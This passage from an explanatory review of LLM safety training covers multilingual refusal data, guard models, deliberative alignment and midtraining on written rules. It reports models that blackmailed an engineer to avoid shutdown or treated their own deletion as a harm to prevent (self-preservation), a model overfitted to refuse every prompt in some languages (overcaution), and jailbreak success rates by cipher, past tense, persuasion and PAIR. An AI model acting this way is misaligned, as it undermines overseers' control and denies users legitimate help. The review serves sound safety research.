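| English | Translated | 0.2% | 61.0% | 44.2% |

All three versions nearly eliminated harmful answers, but translated prompts severely reduced accuracy on questions with four options. Guessing would score 25%, so the model, which scored 25.2% or less, seems to have largely stopped answering them properly. The team attributes this to overfitting, in which the model learns to refuse every prompt in those languages. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost much less accuracy, falling from 31.6% to 30.0% with translated prompts and answers, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

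In the same tests, Self-Defence reduced Llama's harmful response rate only to 7.9% and lowered its exam accuracy in other languages to 32.5%. Keeping the prompts in English took fewer resources and was more effective, and the improvement extended to harmful prompts in the other languages. But the ten training languages were the same ten as in MultiJail, so the tests included no unseen language. Zhang and colleagues also trained on refusals alone and tested usefulness with exam questions, which don't show whether the model would still answer a harmless question about killing weeds.

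### How many languages a guard model needs

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and train a guard model to screen its prompts and answers. PolyGuard, a guard model from 2025, covers 17 languages and relies heavily on machine-translated data. For *CultureGuard*, NVIDIA researchers trained a guard model on about a third as much data, covering nine languages, and adapted some of the English examples to local cultures before translating them. Their model averaged an F1 score of 84.2 out of 100 across eight multilingual tests, while PolyGuard averaged 83.1. The F1 score combines the share of harmful items a guard model catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

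They also varied the number of training languages, starting with English and Hindi. The table shows average F1 scores for prompts in 17 languages, including those used in training.

| Training languages | Languages added | NVIDIA's test | PolyGuard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 85.0 | 79.0 |
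| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from increasing the number of training languages from two to four. With four, 13 of the 17 test languages were still new to the model, yet training on eight of those 13 raised the average by only 1.0 point on NVIDIA's test. This suggests that the model wasn't doing much worse in languages it hadn't seen. However, each added language probably also brought more examples, so the earlier improvement may partly reflect the amount of data. The test languages also didn't include any low-resource languages, such as Hausa or Amharic, so the results don't show that four training languages would be enough to protect people who write in them.

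For chat models, the evidence on adding languages is less consistent. In 2026, Krasnodębska and colleagues compared datasets of similar size with and without English (34,668 and 31,779 examples). Including English reduced harmful answers in lower-resource languages in the larger model but increased them in the smaller one. The mix of languages can therefore matter even when the amount of data changes little.

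### Errors in translation and blind spots in generated prompts

More translated data can be worse than less if much of it is faulty. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of Hindi preference training in which 40,000 filtered translations did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also cite LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore whose developers found that naively translated training data reduced its performance. If a mistranslation makes a harmful request harmless but the paired answer is still a refusal, the model learns to refuse a harmless request.

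NVIDIA's filter for *CultureGuard* looks for this error by translating each item back into English and checking whether a guard model still gives it the same safety label. Filtering on this label check and on translation quality raised the average F1 score from 83.1 to 84.2. Adapting examples to local cultures had raised it by a similar amount, from 81.7 to 82.8.

But the filtering can also remove examples of local harms. After adapting an example to another culture, the researchers kept it only if a panel of models gave it the same label as the English original. This removes faulty adaptations, along with any request that is harmless in the United States but harmful in India. Such requests are among the main reasons to adapt a dataset.

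Generated prompts have a related weakness, because a model can't write about a harm it hasn't learned about. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their 8-billion-parameter generator limited the variety and quality of their data. Their filter limits the data further by discarding any harmful request that Llama Guard 3 misclassifies as safe. An automatic measure of variety won't detect what is missing if it counts only the categories its makers thought of.

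The dataset from Neuwinger and colleagues is much larger, but it comes from the same few thousand English prompts. For each prompt and language, the team produced a translated template and two paraphrases, then filled each in five ways, for up to 15 harmful versions. Further paraphrases or fills added little variety. More versions of a request about fraud would still be about fraud, so covering a new kind of harm requires a new starting prompt. The Aya team also had a model expand a small set of prompts for training, but native speakers had written the originals.

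To add local content to the prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma 4 list relevant groups, events and institutions for each language, and had Gemini check the lists. On the HarmBench prompts, seven of the eight models gave fewer harmful answers to the local versions than to plain translations. But in TukaBench's English tests, prompts written by Nigerians got more harmful answers than the standard ones. One possible reason is that Gemma chose well-known references that other models also recognise as sensitive, while the local writers chose less familiar ones. Neuwinger's team also made local versions of only some prompts, which could explain part of the difference.

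Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated the prompts as natural and culturally fitting. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened prompt still seemed harmful. If a developer trained a model to answer those disputed prompts fully in order to reduce over-refusal, the model could learn to help with requests that many speakers of the language would want it to decline.

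## Can training on written rules make up for missing prompts?

Users will send requests unlike any prompt developers have collected, however large the dataset. A model that has learned why it should refuse might depend less on having seen a similar request. For example, a model taught not to help people get money by deception could apply that rule to a *jeonse* scam without having seen an example, if it knew how the Korean rental deposit system works.

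Constitutional training, which Del Pinal and colleagues used in their narrow-training experiment, is an early method based on this idea. A constitution's written principles influence the training answers, but the training data doesn't include the principles themselves, so the model still has to infer the rules from examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches models the rules directly. OpenAI argues that inferring rules from examples takes a lot of data and leaves the limits unclear, and that models make mistakes because they have to answer difficult requests immediately. It therefore applied the method to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

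### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The training then has four steps:

1. OpenAI sorts safety prompts into categories and gives the model each prompt together with the policy text for its category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
2. A second model, which can also see the policies, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
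3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them. The model must now produce the same reasoning without seeing the policy, so it learns both what the policy says and how to apply it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to more prompts, and the second model rewards responses that follow the policies.

People don't have to write any of the reasoning or answers, but the first and last steps still need prompts. The prompts' categories determine which policies the model is trained to apply. If a developer had a policy on election fraud but no prompts about it, the model would get no direct training in applying that policy.

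OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT and at answering harmless prompts from XSTest. In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, identified the relevant policy and refused. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the written policies contributed.

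OpenAI also reports that the method generalises well to requests unlike those in the training data. It doesn't specify in its announcement which prompts it left out of training for this test, so we can't tell from the claim alone whether the method can make up for a missing language, kind of harm or style of wording. The evidence from harmful requests reworded in the past tense is mixed. They often got past o1-preview and o1-mini, but in a later test o3 resisted them better than the Claude models did.

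### The same prompts with reasoning instead of refusals

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* allows a more direct comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and harmless ones from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set. In one version, GPT-4o answered the harmful prompts with plain refusals. In the other, GPT-4o followed written guidelines to reason in steps, review its reasoning, score how safe that reasoning was, and base the final answer on the lowest score. The team kept only examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then removed the guidelines from those examples before training.

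The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model gave an unsafe answer for each type of training answer and number of harmful prompts.

| Test | Refusals, 800 prompts | Refusals, 5,000 prompts | Reasoning, 800 prompts | Reasoning, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Published jailbreak prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Requests framed as a cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
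| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

Training on 800 prompts with reasoning protected the model better against all four unfamiliar styles than training on 5,000 with plain refusals. The same was true of the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding more plain refusals didn't reliably help, and for three of the four styles the smaller model did worse with 5,000 of them than with 800. The larger sets also had 30,000 harmless prompts instead of 2,500, which may have contributed.

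This is better evidence than the team's other test, which sampled many answers and counted only the safest. With 64 samples, persuasive arguments succeeded 32% of the time against the smaller model trained on 5,000 refusals, down from 92% with a single answer. But a model that answers safely 5% of the time would give at least one safe answer in 64 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

Reasoning about harm didn't always lead to refusal. One model gave its reasoning the lowest possible safety score but still answered the harmful request. In the version with 800 prompts, published jailbreak prompts succeeded 30% of the time after training on step-by-step reasoning alone, almost the same rate as with plain refusals. Adding self-review reduced the rate to 11%, and requiring the model to check its safety score before answering reduced it to 4.5%. Much of the improvement on this test therefore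 came from teaching the model to act on its own assessment.

The quality of the reasoning mattered too. When a smaller DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning instead of GPT-4o, harmful requests phrased in the past tense succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% with GPT-4o's plain refusals. Adding guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and cultural sensitivity reduced the success rate from 64% to 34%.

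Other defences were also more effective than training on written guidelines. Starting from a finished Llama 3 chat model, the team's method reduced the success rate of persuasive arguments from 32% to 26%. Two methods that change a model's internal activity, one of them circuit breakers, reduced it to 4% and 2%. Training on the guidelines caused little over-refusal, lowering the model's XSTest score from 95% to 92%.

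### Reasons compared with examples

Anthropic found a similar benefit from explaining good behaviour, though in a different setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to protect itself or achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They attribute this behaviour in Claude 4 models largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without the tools a model uses when it acts on its own.

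The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every training set had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

A third dataset was less like the tests. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The scenario-based training needed about 28 times as much text for a similar result. Good explanations can therefore help a model behave well in situations missing from its examples. But these tests concern the model's own conduct,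 so the results may not apply to refusing users' harmful requests.

More varied training situations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to the harmful requests they used in reinforcement learning. Behaviour in the agentic tests then improved faster, even though the requests were the same and the tools were of no use in answering them.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on documents that discussed the rules and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the rules. Agentic misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A comparison method based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. However, the comparison method did not include reinforcement learning,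 and with enough examples it matched midtraining in Qwen3.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than more detailed rules. They wrote three versions of the same five rules: one without explanations, one with reasons, and one of the same length as the second but with many subrules instead of reasons. Both longer versions improved behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* gives the example of a model that treated its own deletion as an irreversible action the rules were meant to prevent.

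Anthropic's constitution changed in this direction in January 2026, when the company moved away from a simple list of principles (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*).

Rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations can also improve models beyond the subjects used in training, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* that results improved on 44 of 53 tests and that nobody had directly compared this approach with Anthropic's.

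### Rules that a model reads about but never practises

The strongest evidence that examples still matter comes from *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). In its invented game, a model assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven rules. The models read documents describing all seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples required only five of them.

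The models followed those five rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions. In a second experiment, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on four rules made models follow the other four less often.

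A few contradictory examples could also override a model's training on written rules. The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its responses still described the charter correctly and expressed support for it.

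If refusal works the same way, a small share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data could undo much of the benefit of written rules, and asking the model about its rules wouldn't reveal the problem. But the charter's rules are arbitrary. One, for example, gives priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Rules against different kinds of harm have more in common with each other, which may be why, in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, refusal spread to kinds of harm missing from training. In addition, Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

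Documents that only depict good behaviour may have even less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well in fictional situations. The benefit largely disappeared after reasoning training and in more realistic tests. These documents didn't teach a set of rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about methods that do.

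### Gaps in the rules

Written rules can have the same gaps as a set of prompts because their writers may overlook the same harms. Wang and colleagues found such a gap when they tested their models against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly revises a harmful request. Even after training on guided reasoning, the smaller model gave unsafe answers 68% of the time. Most successful attempts involved invented roles or scenarios, so the team added a guideline about these to the model's instructions, and the rate fell to 14%. The same guideline made no difference to the model trained on plain refusals, which still gave unsafe answers 96% of the time.

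The team closed most of the gap without collecting prompts or retraining the model, which is a practical advantage of rules. But they wrote the guideline after seeing how the attack worked, so the result doesn't show that rules written in advance would cover harms or tactics nobody has thought of.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He considers the method excellent for teaching a model to follow a content policy, but argues that it can prevent only the bad behaviour that the rules forbid. He also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that don't reason about policies, so new ones may target the reasoning.

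Even when rules cover a request, they may conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles in developers' written rules against each other, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguous passages. Examples can help by showing which principle takes priority. Local harms raise a similar problem, since a rule against helping with illegal acts doesn't specify which country's law applies.

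### Reasoning in other languages

A model may learn to apply its rules only in the language of its training examples. Al Sahili tested this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a 2026 project for the AI safety education organisation BlueDot. The test used STAR-1, about 1,000 examples that pair prompts with reasoning about safety policies, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons in the user's language. The table shows the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

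| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts and reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but translating the prompts made a much larger difference, accounting for 14.5 of the 16.6 points gained over English-only training on StrongREJECT and 7.8 of the 8.8 on JailbreakBench. The remaining gains of 2.1 and 1.0 points are so small that another training run might not reproduce them. The model trained on translated reasoning also often did better in English than the English-only model. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same reasoning in several languages makes a model less dependent on English wording.

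These results come from one small model and an automatic grader, and they don't include refusals of harmless prompts. None of the five languages is low-resource, either. In Amharic or Yoruba, the main difficulty may be understanding the request, which a model must do before it can reason about which rule applies. A reasoning model could try translating the request into English first, much as o1 decoded the cipher, but this would help only if it knew the language well enough to translate correctly.
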